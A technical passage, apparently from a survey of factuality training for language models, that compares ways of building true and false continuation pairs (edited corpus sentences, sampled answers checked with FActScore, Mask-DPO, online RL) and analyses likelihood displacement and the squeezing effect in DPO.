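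A program replaced a phrase in a correct passage with a phrase of the same type from another passage. In an example about the footballer Thierry Henry, "Paris" becomes "Montreal, Quebec, Canada" in a sentence about where he was born. Some of the replacement phrases came from Wikipedia passages that a search tool retrieved because they resembled the conversation, excluding the passages that annotators had marked as relevant. Others came from passages that the model wrote, after a classifier removed those that agreed with the marked ones.

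The loss applies a likelihood term to the original words and an unlikelihood term to the borrowed phrase, so it doesn't penalize harmless words. The likelihood term also applies to any words after the borrowed phrase, which has the side effect of training the model to continue smoothly after an error.

Retrieved passages are not false in themselves. One may correctly give another player's birthplace, and the program makes a false statement by moving that place into a sentence about Henry. Using the retrieved passages directly as false continuations would penalise true statements for being off topic.

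Sun and colleagues tested the choice of replacements by removing parts of the method. The score below, from 0 to 100, measures how many words a reply shares with the correct passage.

| Source of the altered passages | Familiar topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 | 16.9 |
| Random passages | 20.8 | 17.4 |
| Retrieved passages only | 21.7 | 17.5 |
| Retrieved and model-written passages | 22.3 | 18.0 |

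Training with random passages gave about half the total improvement, and choosing confusing ones gave the rest. Word overlap is only a rough sign of accuracy, but human annotators who checked replies with Google also found an improvement. On familiar topics, they judged 89% of MixCL's replies factual, compared with 76% for ordinary BART. On new topics, the figures were 87% and 82%. Each comparison used 100 conversations.

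### Having a large model write the error

A large language model can change a fact and adjust the surrounding grammar to fit, which a simple swap cannot do. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) did this at scale for code autocomplete, where a model fills a gap in a file and may call a function or use a variable that does not exist.

Erfanian and colleagues took about 400,000 gaps from public code in eight programming languages. GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 then wrote about 2.5 million wrong completions, each with an invented method, argument, variable or import. The programmer's original line served as the true continuation. Using three models added variety because each invented names differently. The researchers did not run the code to confirm that the completions were wrong, and an invented name could exist in another file of the project.

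They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 100,000 of these examples with three different losses. They tested on Delulu, a set of 1,950 gaps in code, and measured the share of completions that exactly matched the programmer's line.

| Training | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| None | 42.9% |
| Likelihood loss on the true half only | 61.7% |
| ORPO, on both halves | 62.4% |
| DPO, on both halves | 24.2% |

ORPO adds a preference term to the likelihood loss on the true completions and uses no reference model. It scored only 0.7 points higher than training on the true completions alone, so nearly all of the gain came from them.

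Erfanian and colleagues attribute DPO's collapse to completions that ran past the end of the gap. But cutting each completion to the correct number of lines raised DPO's score only to 25.8%, so most of the drop must have another cause. One possible cause is that training on the difference in log-probability between two nearly identical texts can lower the probability of both.

Erfanian and colleagues also compare the four types of invented name by training on one type at a time. Training on methods, arguments or variables gave almost the same score, about 57%, which they take as a sign that learning to avoid one type of error carries over to the others. However, these runs used only the true half of each pair, so the false completions never entered the loss, and the result is little evidence about which errors to include in a set of pairs.

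### How hard the false continuation should be

A false continuation is hard if it is difficult to tell from the truth. "Yo-Yo Ma was born in Thursday" is very easy, while "Yo-Yo Ma was born in Lyon" is much harder.

Crude edits, such as replacing a place with a weekday, teach the model little about facts. The logistic loss gives almost no gradient on a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. DPO still gives a gradient on such a pair, but the model can widen the margin by learning to recognise the edit. A close edit leaves the model little to learn from except the fact. But it also makes the two continuations nearly identical, which can cause the problem just described for DPO, and it makes mistakes in the labels harder to notice.

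The log-probability gap before training is the most direct measure of hardness because it compares the probabilities that the model being trained assigns to the true and false continuations. Some studies instead measure hardness by how other models respond. Erfanian and colleagues showed each false completion to three smaller models, without warning that it might be wrong, and recorded the share that accepted it, which they call the fool rate. Training on 5,000 easy, medium or hard examples then gave exact-match rates on Delulu of 32.7%, 37.4% and 37.7%, respectively.

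This is weak evidence for hard negatives. All three scores are below the untrained model's 42.9%, so the comparison shows only which small dataset lowered the score least. A separate run on 5,000 examples chosen without regard to difficulty scored 18.7%, far below even the easy group, which suggests that something other than difficulty has a large effect at this size. With about 16,600 examples per group, the groups differed by less than one point. These runs also trained only on the true half of each example, so they tested which gaps in the code were useful for training, not which false completions were.

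In *Teaching with Lies*, Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025) did train on the false answers, though their models learned to detect hallucinated answers rather than write true ones. They used DPO on 17,000 pairs from two datasets, the medical MedHallu and the more general HaluEval. A fact-checking model, MiniCheck, estimated how well the source text supported each false answer. Pandit and colleagues discarded false answers that scored below 0.25 and trained on the rest in order from least to best supported.

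Compared with random sampling, this raised Llama-3.2-3B's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 69.4 to 75.9 on MedHallu and from 63.1 to 75.3 on HaluEval. The one-billion-parameter version's F1 score rose from 52.8 to 66.4 on MedHallu, but its accuracy was only 52.7%. A detector that calls every answer false would have an F1 score of 66.7 on a test with equal numbers of true and false answers, so the smaller model may have learned to do little more than call answers false.

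The hardest false answers seem to have helped the larger model. When Pandit and colleagues also removed answers that scored above 0.75, the model's average F1 score over the two datasets fell from 75.6 to 71.2. Hallucinated answers worked better than ordinary failed answers from a language model, with an F1 score of 72.9 on MedHallu compared with 69.1.

It is less clear that the order matters. Pandit and colleagues describe comparing random selection with a curriculum, which leaves open whether the two runs used the same false answers. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) found that ordering prompts from easy to difficult did no better than random order for a Tulu model. It defined difficult prompts as those where the model's own answers scored low on average, which is different from how closely the two halves of a pair resemble each other. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning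 for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) separates these two kinds of difficulty and compares four orderings that combine them. Until a study holds the pairs fixed and varies only their order, random order is a reasonable default.

Selecting for hardness also concentrates labelling mistakes, because an edit that accidentally stayed true will look very convincing. Suppose 3% of edits stayed true, and a judge accepts 95% of those and 20% of the false ones. About 13% of the accepted edits will then be true. When people can check only some of the pairs by hand, they should check more of the hardest ones.

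### Errors that enter with the edits

Some edits leave the sentence true, such as replacing "Paris" with "France" in the sentence about Ma. A contradiction classifier catches many of these, but it should compare the altered claim with other relevant passages in the corpus as well as with the original sentence. Reviewers can then estimate how many remain by checking a random sample by hand. If they find 10 true edits in a sample of 200, the rate is 5%, with a margin of error of about three points either way. In FACTOR's Wikipedia sample, about 2% of the edits were still true after filtering.

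Altering a true sentence can produce another true sentence when there are several correct answers. For example, a document about Toni Morrison might say that she wrote *Beloved* and mention *Sula* elsewhere, and swapping one title for the other leaves the sentence true. Swaps within a document are especially prone to this because the other names in it often have the same relation to the subject. MixCL excludes passages that agree with the ones annotators marked, but this cannot catch a correct answer that nobody marked. It is safer to edit facts with only one answer, such as a year of birth, or to look up every correct answer in a database and exclude them all.

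Statements in a corpus can go out of date, and a false alteration can become true. In Wan and Bansal's example, replacing Manchester City with Arsenal would have made the sentence about Arteta's coaching job false in 2016, but Arsenal appointed him head coach in 2019. A model trained on that pair without a date would learn to give less probability to a statement that had since come true. Including the document's date in the prefix makes clear what time both statements refer to. For undated text, searching a newer corpus before training can flag outdated claims about jobs, records, prices and populations.

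**Cues that reveal the false half.** In early trials, Erfanian and colleagues' generators invented names that began with "Fake" or "Bogus", which a model could avoid without learning anything about the code. The researchers changed the instructions to ask for plausible names. Another early version put false imports after the first use of the imported code, so a model could recognize them by their position.

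The clue can also be subtle. In an example from Pandit and colleagues, the true answer to a question about chemotherapy begins "While not providing conclusive evidence", and the false one says that the treatment "plays a critical role". The cautious wording in TruthfulQA is the same kind of clue.

One way to test for these clues is to train a classifier on the continuations without their prefixes, as Namjoo and colleagues did with the answers in TruthfulQA. If the wording contains no clues, the classifier should score about 50%. A higher score does not always mean that the pairs are flawed, because a large model may have learned that the human heart doesn't have three chambers. A simple classifier that uses only length, punctuation, negation and hedging cannot use such facts, so if it scores above chance, the problem is in the wording.

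For short factual edits, a balanced design removes the clue altogether. Each value appears equally often as a true answer and as a false one:

| Cellist | True birthplace | False birthplace |
|---|---|---|
| Yo-Yo Ma | Paris | Oxford |
| Jacqueline du Pré | Oxford | Baku |
| Mstislav Rostropovich | Baku | Paris |

A classifier given only the city's name cannot beat 50% on these pairs. Training on them also does not favour or penalise any of the three cities overall, so the model has to use the cellist's name.

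When a large model writes the false half, the same model can paraphrase the true half so that both have a similar style, but the paraphrase then needs its own factual check. It also helps to test the trained model on false text from another source. When Pandit and colleagues trained their larger detector on MedHallu alone, its F1 score on HaluEval was 62.7, lower than the untrained model's 72.6. Training on both datasets raised the score to 75.3.

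## Sampling the model and checking its claims against a corpus

An altered sentence contains an error that a person or a program chose, which the model might not make. Sampling uses the model's own errors instead. The model answers the same prompt several times, and a checker compares each answer with the reference corpus. Because the same model writes both the true and the false answer in each pair, the two tend to differ less in style than a corpus sentence and a machine-written alteration.

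The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Collect prompts about subjects that the corpus covers, such as "Write a short biography of Yo-Yo Ma."
2. Sample several answers to each prompt, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
3. Split each answer into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris."
4. Retrieve relevant passages from the corpus and have a language model decide whether they support each claim.
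5. Score each answer by the share of its claims that the corpus supports, then pair a higher-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one.

The pairs are usually used to train the model with DPO. A preferred answer with eight correct claims out of ten still contains two errors, which the loss also makes more likely, so the pairs do not strictly contrast a true continuation with a false one.

### FActScore and what "not supported" can hide

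Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the checker that much of this work uses. For an answer y, the score is

f(y) = number of claims in y that the source supports / number of claims in y.

A model's FActScore is averaged over only the prompts it answers, so refusals do not lower it. Min and colleagues scored individual claims because sentences were too coarse. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

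The score is based on the assumptions that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia roughly meet these conditions. When human annotators checked biographies of 183 people, at about $4 per biography, ChatGPT scored 58.3%. An automated version's average scores came within two percentage points of the human ones, but errors in opposite directions cancel in an average over many answers. They may not cancel in the scores of individual answers, which training pairs depend on.

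The label "not supported" covers more than false claims. Min and colleagues examined 30 such claims from PerplexityAI, a chatbot that searches the web.

| What the annotators found | Claims |
|---|---|
| One Wikipedia sentence contradicts the claim | 13 |
| The page omits something it would probably mention if true | 7 |
| The claim is subjective | 5 |
| The annotator made a mistake | 3 |
| The claim is irrelevant | 1 |
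| Wikipedia contradicts itself | 1 |

Fewer than half were direct contradictions. One claim, that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to charity, did not appear on the page but could easily be true.

With a newer model, the share of contradictions can be much smaller. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had GPT-5 mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory and checked samples using three labels. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, the evidence supported 68.4% of claims, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% undecided. A two-label checker would have marked nearly a third of these claims "not supported", although about 96% of those were undecided rather than refuted. Wikipedia had no article for 43% of the subjects the model selected.

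FActScore counts refuted and undecided claims alike as unsupported, which can reverse which answer in a training pair is preferred. Suppose one answer has eight supported claims, one refuted and one undecided, while another has seven supported, none refuted and three undecided. The first scores 0.8 and the second 0.7, although only the first contains a known error. With three labels, the trainer can penalise refuted claims and ignore undecided ones, or at least weight them differently.

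Splitting an answer into claims adds errors. *VeriFact* (2025) found 70.4% of the facts that FActScore extracts to be incomplete, and notes that the method has no separate step for restoring context. In an example from *CREDENCE* (2026), FActScore's splitter turned a report of what some people "said they thought" into a stronger statement of belief. The checker may then reject a claim that the answer never made. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) analyzed the errors of a similar system and found that its checker sometimes accepted ambiguous or outdated evidence.

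Weighting all claims equally also matters for training. A wrong birthplace lowers an answer's score no more than a wrong middle name, and a model can offset either error by adding safe, trivial claims. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) proposes scores that take importance into account.

### Factuality tuning on biographies and medical questions

Tian and colleagues used this procedure in 2023 to train Llama-1 and Llama-2, each with 7 billion parameters. Their prompts covered 355 well-known people and 200 medical conditions, and they kept 59 of the people and 50 of the conditions for testing. Llama-1 wrote ten short biographies of each person and six answers to each of six questions about each condition. Two answers to the same prompt became a training pair if their scores differed, which allows up to 13,320 pairs for the biographies and 13,500 for the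 medical questions.

They compared two ways of scoring the answers. The first used FActScore: GPT-3.5 extracted the claims, and a small fine-tuned Llama model checked them against Wikipedia. The second used no corpus. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama-1 answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of the 20 replies that matched the most common one.

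Before DPO, they fine-tuned each model on all the sampled answers with the ordinary likelihood loss. The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect claims per answer for Llama-2. "Chat" is Meta's conversational version of Llama-2, trained on human preferences.

| Version | Biographies: correct | Errors | Share correct | Medical: correct | Errors | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
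| Chat | 19.0 | 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 | 5.5 | 63.6% |
| Likelihood loss only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 | 6.8 | 63.5% |
| DPO, Wikipedia checks | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 | 3.5 | 78.3% |
| DPO, agreement of 20 answers | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 | 4.8 | 70.4% |

The Wikipedia-checked model's error rate was 58% lower than the chat version's on biographies (10.5% versus 25.2% of claims) and 40% lower on medical questions (21.7% versus 36.4%). Its biographies also contained about two fewer correct claims. Compared with likelihood training, training with Wikipedia checks increased correct claims and reduced errors for both Llama models on both tasks, although Llama-1's correct claims on medical questions rose only from 10.75 to 10.88.

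The agreement score never increased the number of correct claims while also reducing the number of errors. It lowered the number of correct claims in three of the four settings, and in the fourth, Llama-1 on medical questions, it raised the number of errors from 6.3 to 6.9. Tian and colleagues do not test why, but one possible reason is that the score can only steer the model away from facts it is unsure of, even when its guesses are correct. Suppose a biography correctly names the school Ma attended, but only 7 of the 20 new answers agree on any one school. The claim scores 0.35, and training lowers its probability even though it is true. Checking the claim against a corpus could distinguish this correct guess from a wrong one, because Wikipedia would support it.

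The agreement score's second flaw is that it does not check whether the most common answer matches the claim. If a biography puts Ma's birth in London and 18 of the 20 new answers are Paris, the claim about London scores 0.9. The score measures how consistently the model answers a question, so a false claim can still score high.

Human evaluators confirmed most of the improvement for Llama-1 trained using Wikipedia checks. They rated 84.6% of the claims in its biographies correct, compared with 58.2% after training with the likelihood loss alone. On medical questions, the share rose from 66.2% to 83.8%. FActScore gave the trained model's biographies 92.1%, so it overstated their accuracy but not the size of the gain.

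The benefit was smaller when Tian and colleagues started from the chat version of Llama-2. Errors in biographies fell from 6.4 to 4.1, and correct claims rose from 19.0 to 19.9. On medical questions, both counts barely changed.

### Facts that the model does not know

One way to improve these pairs is to give the model source passages when it writes the preferred answer. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *FLAME* with Llama-2 7B, training on biographies of 500 people and testing on 183 others. The model wrote more accurate biographies when its prompt included retrieved passages. The researchers then trained it to write without the passages.

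| Model or training | FActScore | Correct claims | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Untrained, with retrieved passages | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Likelihood loss on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Likelihood loss on retrieval-aided biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, both halves its own, ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, retrieval-aided preferred to its own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

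Training on the most accurate preferred answers produced the least accurate model. Lin and colleagues attribute this to facts in those answers that were unfamiliar to the model. For example, a biography written with retrieval might give the year a little-known politician took office. If the model can't already recall that year, it can't learn from the example to recall such years in general, but it can learn to include them in biographies. It then gives a year when asked about someone else, whether or not it can recall the correct one.

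Gu and colleagues saw the same thing with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When they gave the model a reference document only while it wrote the preferred answers, the share of correct sentences on their test fell from 49.2% to 39.4%. The model had learned to write much more but lacked the knowledge to do so accurately. The number of correct sentences nearly doubled, from 461 to 877, but the number of incorrect ones rose from 476 to 1,347.

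Gu and colleagues suggest a different cause: the two halves came from different prompts. Text written from a document differs in detail and phrasing from text written from memory, so DPO can reward those features instead of truth. Neither study separates this explanation from the first. An experiment could do so by using retrieval-aided answers for the preferred half but keeping only the facts that the model already gives correctly without the document.

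Both explanations are reasons not to pair a corpus passage with the model's own answer. The passage may contain facts the model doesn't know, and its style differs from the model's. Pairing a corpus sentence with an altered, false version of it avoids the difference in style, but the true version can still contain an unfamiliar fact. Before training on such a pair, a trainer can ask the model about the fact several times and keep the pair only if the model answers correctly at least occasionally.

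Outside text is less of a problem when the prompt contains most of what the model needs. That may be why training on programmers' own lines worked well in the code autocomplete experiment described earlier, since the surrounding file contains much of the information needed to complete each one.

### Confining the loss to the right sentences

If a preferred answer has five correct sentences out of six and the rejected one has three out of six, plain DPO makes one false sentence more likely and three true ones less likely. It therefore pushes four of the twelve sentences in the wrong direction.

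Mask-DPO, the method of Gu and colleagues, removes those four sentences from the loss. Let r(s) be the log-probability of a sentence s under the model being trained minus its log-probability under the reference model, with the preceding text as context. Plain DPO sums r over every sentence in each half. Mask-DPO uses

h = Σ r(s) over correct sentences in the preferred answer − Σ r(s) over false sentences in the rejected answer,

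and puts h into the DPO formula. The other sentences remain only as context.

The labels come from ANAH-v2, a model trained to mark hallucinated sentences. Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 8,000 questions and tested it on 177 questions about other topics.

| Training | Correct sentences | Incorrect sentences | Share correct | Share correct by FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
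| None | 461 | 476 | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| Plain DPO | 447 | 206 | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| Mask-DPO | 548 | 161 | 77.5% | 25.6% |

The mask raised the share of correct sentences by nine points over plain DPO. The model trained with the mask also wrote more correct sentences than the untrained model, while the one trained with plain DPO wrote slightly fewer. One would expect this if plain DPO was suppressing true sentences in rejected answers.

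ANAH-v2 both labelled the training answers and scored the results, which favours the models trained on its labels. The total gain was 28 points when scored by ANAH-v2 but 6 on FActScore, which counts claims instead of sentences. The mask itself added about two points on FActScore.

Training Llama on pairs it wrote itself raised the share correct to 77.5%, while pairs written by another model, InternLM2-7B, raised it to only 59.4%. Covering more topics also helped more than asking extra questions about the same ones. With the same amount of data, one question about each of 2,682 topics gave 69.0%, while three questions about each of 894 topics gave 65.0%.

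Gu and colleagues argue that the training changed what the model knows, not just how it selects among its answers. They had each model write up to 256 answers to a question and kept the one with the best score. The untrained model's best answers reached 81.0% and the trained model's reached 94.1%, so sampling more answers did not close the gap. Selection alone still helped the untrained model considerably, since its best of 16 answers scored 73.4%, slightly above the 70.7% for a single answer from the trained model under the same sampling. ANAH-v2 again scored the answers, and a model that had learned to leave out doubtful sentences would keep its advantage in this test even if it knew nothing new.

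### Agreement among samples in place of a corpus

When no suitable corpus exists, agreement among a model's answers can supply labels. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, did this with less computation than Tian and colleagues had used. The model writes 30 answers to a prompt. A small program treats each sentence as a claim, converts it into an embedding and groups similar sentences across all the answers. An answer gains one point for each sentence whose group has at least two members and loses one point for every other sentence. The answers with the highest and lowest totals form a pair for DPO.

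This score is based on the claim itself, unlike the 20-answer score. A sentence placing Ma's birth in London counts as consistent only if a similar sentence appears elsewhere.

The researchers trained two small models on 2,097 prompts and compared the results with those of FactAlign, an existing method that uses labels checked against Wikipedia. Each cell gives the share of supported claims and, in brackets, the number of claims per answer.

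| Model and test | Untrained | FactAlign | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, general topics | 79.8% (121) | 83.3% (120) | 82.1% (144) |
| Llama-3-8B, biographies | 55.9% (61) | 57.1% (57) | 58.0% (68) |
| Phi-3-mini, general topics | 78.0% (90) | 81.2% (114) | 84.6% (71) |
| Phi-3-mini, biographies | 41.7% (88) | 47.1% (101) | 51.8% (67) |

Agreement did better than FactAlign in three of the four comparisons. But FactAlign also uses a different loss, so the table does not show that agreement is a better source of labels than Wikipedia.

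The two models improved in different ways. Multiplying the shares by the claim counts suggests that Llama's biographies gained about five correct claims and nearly two errors, while Phi's lost about two correct claims and 19 errors. Chen and colleagues found that Phi's samples agreed less often, so its shorter answers tended to lose fewer points and score higher. When the researchers instead preferred whichever answer was shortest, Phi wrote only 10.6 claims per biography, but its accuracy stayed close to the untrained model's.

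Agreement cannot correct an error that the model makes consistently. If the model writes in 25 of 30 biographies that Ma was born in London, that sentence earns a point each time, while a lone correct answer of "Paris" loses one. Training would then strengthen the false continuation. The method suits errors that vary from sample to sample, such as invented dates, but not misconceptions the model has learned.

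### Fewer errors and less said

A score that measures only the share of correct claims rewards a model for leaving things out. An answer with 20 true claims and 10 false ones scores 67%, while an answer with five true claims and no false ones scores 100%. In biography tests, the counts of true and false claims differ between methods.

| Training | Correct claims: before | After | Errors: before | After |
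|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, Llama-2 7B, Wikipedia checks | 12.2 | 17.1 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| FLAME, Llama-2 70B, factuality pairs only | 21.1 | 19.8 | 26.8 | 23.9 |
| FLAME, Llama-2 70B, factuality and helpfulness pairs | 21.1 | 23.7 | 26.8 | 30.3 |
| Mask-DPO, Llama-3.1 8B | 16.8 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 15.2 |

Mask-DPO tested its model on biographies after training it on other kinds of questions. Training halved the number of errors in the biographies but also cut the number of correct facts by 28%. The model's FActScore rose from 30.3% to 39.4% entirely because it dropped a larger share of its false claims than of its true ones.

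The FLAME rows show a conflict between helpfulness and factuality. Pairs that reward helpfulness favour long, detailed answers, which contain more errors. Training on factuality pairs alone reduced errors, but on general instructions an automated judge preferred the model's replies to those of the helpfulness-trained model only 40.8% of the time. Training on both kinds of pair raised this to 51.7%, but the model then made more errors in biographies than before DPO. The conflict was milder on 241 fact-seeking instructions of other kinds, where factuality pairs alone cut errors from 29.0 to 19.0 and slightly raised the number of correct claims.

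Lin and colleagues limited the damage by discarding factuality pairs whose two responses differed too much in helpfulness. In the earlier fine-tuning stage, they also replaced the human-written answers with the model's own, but only for prompts that called for facts. With both changes, the final model had 25.9 correct claims and 28.5 errors per biography, compared with 24.6 and 35.0 after standard training for helpfulness. The two models were about equally helpful.

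Shorter answers are sometimes better. When asked about Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, the model with standard training wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the FLAME model wrote a short one. Losing detail about well-documented people is harder to defend. Reporting both counts separately for well-known and obscure subjects would show where the model lost detail.

### Offline pairs and online training

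In all the methods so far, the model writes its answers once, before training. Pairs built from these answers are "offline", so as the model changes, they may contain errors it no longer makes. Online reinforcement learning samples and scores new answers throughout training. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they trained to write out its reasoning before answering.

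For the offline pairs, the model wrote ten answers to each of about 4,000 prompts. The researchers scored the answers with VeriScore, a checker similar to FActScore that uses Google searches instead of Wikipedia. For each prompt, they chose the pair with the largest difference in precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. They required the difference to exceed 0.1 and the lengths to be within 10% of each other. Without the length limit, the more accurate answer would usually be the shorter one, and DPO would train the model to write less.

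The online method, GRPO, samples four answers to a prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. For an answer with T claims, F of them supported, the reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0).

The first term rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance. The table gives averages over six sets of prompts. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

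| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Likelihood loss on its best answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Then DPO on offline pairs | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Online, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Online, precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Online, precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| Online, all three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

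Offline pairs brought nearly all the improvement in precision. The paper's recommended version, with precision and relevance, gained only 0.3 points more, but it gave about three more supported claims per answer and its answers were much more helpful.

Much of that difference in helpfulness comes from the reward rather than from training online. With precision as the only reward, the online model's win rate was 43.5%, about six points above the offline model's. Adding the relevance term raised it by another 11 points. The offline pairs were not filtered for relevance, so a fairer comparison would have added a filter, as Lin and colleagues did.

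The row for precision and detail shows why precision and the number of supported claims can both improve while the answers get worse. In an early run, the researchers asked the model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Such an answer scores well on both measures, and length filters do not catch it, so a test of factuality also needs to measure whether the answer addresses the question.

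The study has no human evaluation. It used a faster version of VeriScore for training and the original for testing, so some of the gain in precision may reflect habits that both versions reward.

### When sampled pairs are worth their cost

None of these studies trains the same model on sampled pairs and on altered text, so the evidence for choosing between the two methods is indirect. The poor results with retrieval-aided answers and with another model's answers favour sampling. Sampling also suits long answers, where an editor would have to guess which of many facts the model gets wrong.

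Sampling works only if the model is sometimes right. If it gives the correct birthplace in 10% of its answers, ten samples have a 65% chance of including it at least once. At 1%, the chance is below 10%, and most pairs will compare one wrong birthplace with another. A pair made by altering a corpus sentence always includes the correct birthplace, so this method is better when the model consistently gets a single-answer fact wrong. Training on samples penalizes only the errors that appear in them, and the squeezing effect can shift probability to errors that don't.

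Checking the claims takes the most work. The biographies that Tian and colleagues used for training contained roughly 77,000 claims. Scoring each claim by how well the model's answers agree would take 20 new answers per claim, or about 1.5 million, and paying human annotators $4 per biography would have cost nearly $12,000. Altered text requires checking only one changed fact per pair.

Faster checkers narrow this difference. The method of Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues took 3.3 seconds per prompt to group and score the sentences, while GPT-4 took 1,376 seconds to extract and verify the claims. Neither figure includes the time spent generating the 30 answers.

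The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer, so checking the 40,000 answers behind the offline pairs one at a time would take about 56 days. A parallel version cut this to under five seconds per answer, or just over two days for all of them, but it ran on 32 H100 processors. Online training needed another 40 processors for the model, compared with 16 for DPO. Online training checked fewer answers, about 16,000, but each training step had to wait for the results.

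## Where the removed probability goes

A gap loss controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the true and false continuations, whether the false one comes from an edited sentence or from the model's own samples. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, note that DPO and its variant IPO both depend only on this ratio, measured against the same ratio in the reference model. Either loss therefore allows both probabilities to fall, in which case the lost probability goes to text outside the pair.

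### Logging three curves

A training log should therefore record the log-probability of the true continuation, the log-probability of the false one and the gap as three separate curves. Here is an invented run on the pair "Paris" and "Vienna":

| Step | Log-probability of "Paris" (true) | Log-probability of "Vienna" (false) | Gap | Probability of "Paris" | Probability of all other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
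| 0 | −1.90 | −1.20 | −0.69 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 100 | −1.71 | −2.12 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| 200 | −2.12 | −3.91 | 1.79 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 300 | −3.00 | −6.91 | 3.91 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Training goes as intended for the first 100 steps. The gap keeps growing after that, so a plot of the gap alone would look like steady progress, but "Paris" becomes less likely and ends at a third of its starting probability.

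Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the loss improves but the preferred continuation becomes less probable than it was at the start of training. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, found that DPO lowered the average log-probability of both preferred and rejected answers on test data as well as training data, so the training log should also cover held-out pairs.

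DPO runs often log "rewards" instead of log-probabilities. A reward is β times the change in an answer's log-probability relative to the reference model, so a preferred reward below zero indicates displacement. *ACPO* (2026) describes a run on a vision-language model in which the preferred reward rose briefly and then declined to about +2, while the rejected reward fell to −25. At +2, the preferred answer was still more probable than under the reference model and had lost only part of its earlier gain, although the paper presents this as likelihood displacement.

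In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) also tracked the log-probability of the response in which the model was most confident. This fourth curve helps to show where the probability went. If it rises while the other two fall, the model is moving towards an answer it already favoured, which may be false.

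### The squeezing effect

A penalty tends to feed the most likely remaining output, as it fed "London" in the earlier four-token example. Suppose that after "Yo-Yo Ma was born in" a model gives "London" a probability of 0.60, "Paris" 0.20 and "Vienna" 0.15, and spreads the remaining 0.05 thinly over thousands of tokens, one of which is "Thursday" at 0.0001. One step of size one with the negative likelihood loss on "Vienna" works as follows:

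1. The logit of "Vienna" falls by 0.85. Every other logit rises by that token's current probability, so "London" gets 0.60, "Paris" gets 0.20 and the rare tokens get almost nothing.
2. The softmax exponentiates the logits, which multiplies the term for "London" by 1.82 and the term for "Paris" by 1.22.
3. The softmax then divides by the sum of all the terms, which is now 1.45 times as large as before. "London" grew by more than that and gains probability. "Paris" grew by less and loses some.

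The table compares this step with a step on "Thursday".

| Next token | Before | After penalising "Vienna" | After penalising "Thursday" |
|---|---|---|---|
| London (false) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Paris (true) | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Vienna (false) | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Thursday (false) | 0.0001 | 0.00007 | 0.00002 |
| Other tokens | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

If "Vienna" had lost all its probability and the other tokens had shared it in proportion to their existing probabilities, "Paris" would have risen to 0.24. Targeted Negative Training is designed to produce this outcome.

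Penalising "Thursday" is worse because it had almost no probability to lose, yet the upward pushes on "London" and "Paris" are as strong as when "Vienna" was penalised. "London" gains 0.10, nearly all of it from unpenalised tokens, and "Paris" loses more than it did in the "Vienna" case. The unlikelihood loss avoids this because it multiplies every push by the odds of the penalised token, here about 0.0001.

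DPO lacks that protection because it starts by pushing equally hard on every pair. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces squeezing in vision-language models to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already considers unlikely. DPO's push should fade on such pairs, but the paper argues that it often fades too little. A crude edit in which Ma is born on a Thursday may therefore teach the model little and also do harm.

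*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* analyses the effect of a single penalty in a simplified model whose internal features stay fixed. The penalised output always loses probability, and the most likely of the other outputs always gains it. When one output dominates, as is common after pretraining, all outputs except that one tend to lose probability. The penalty can also change probabilities for other prompts, depending on how similar they are to the training prompt.

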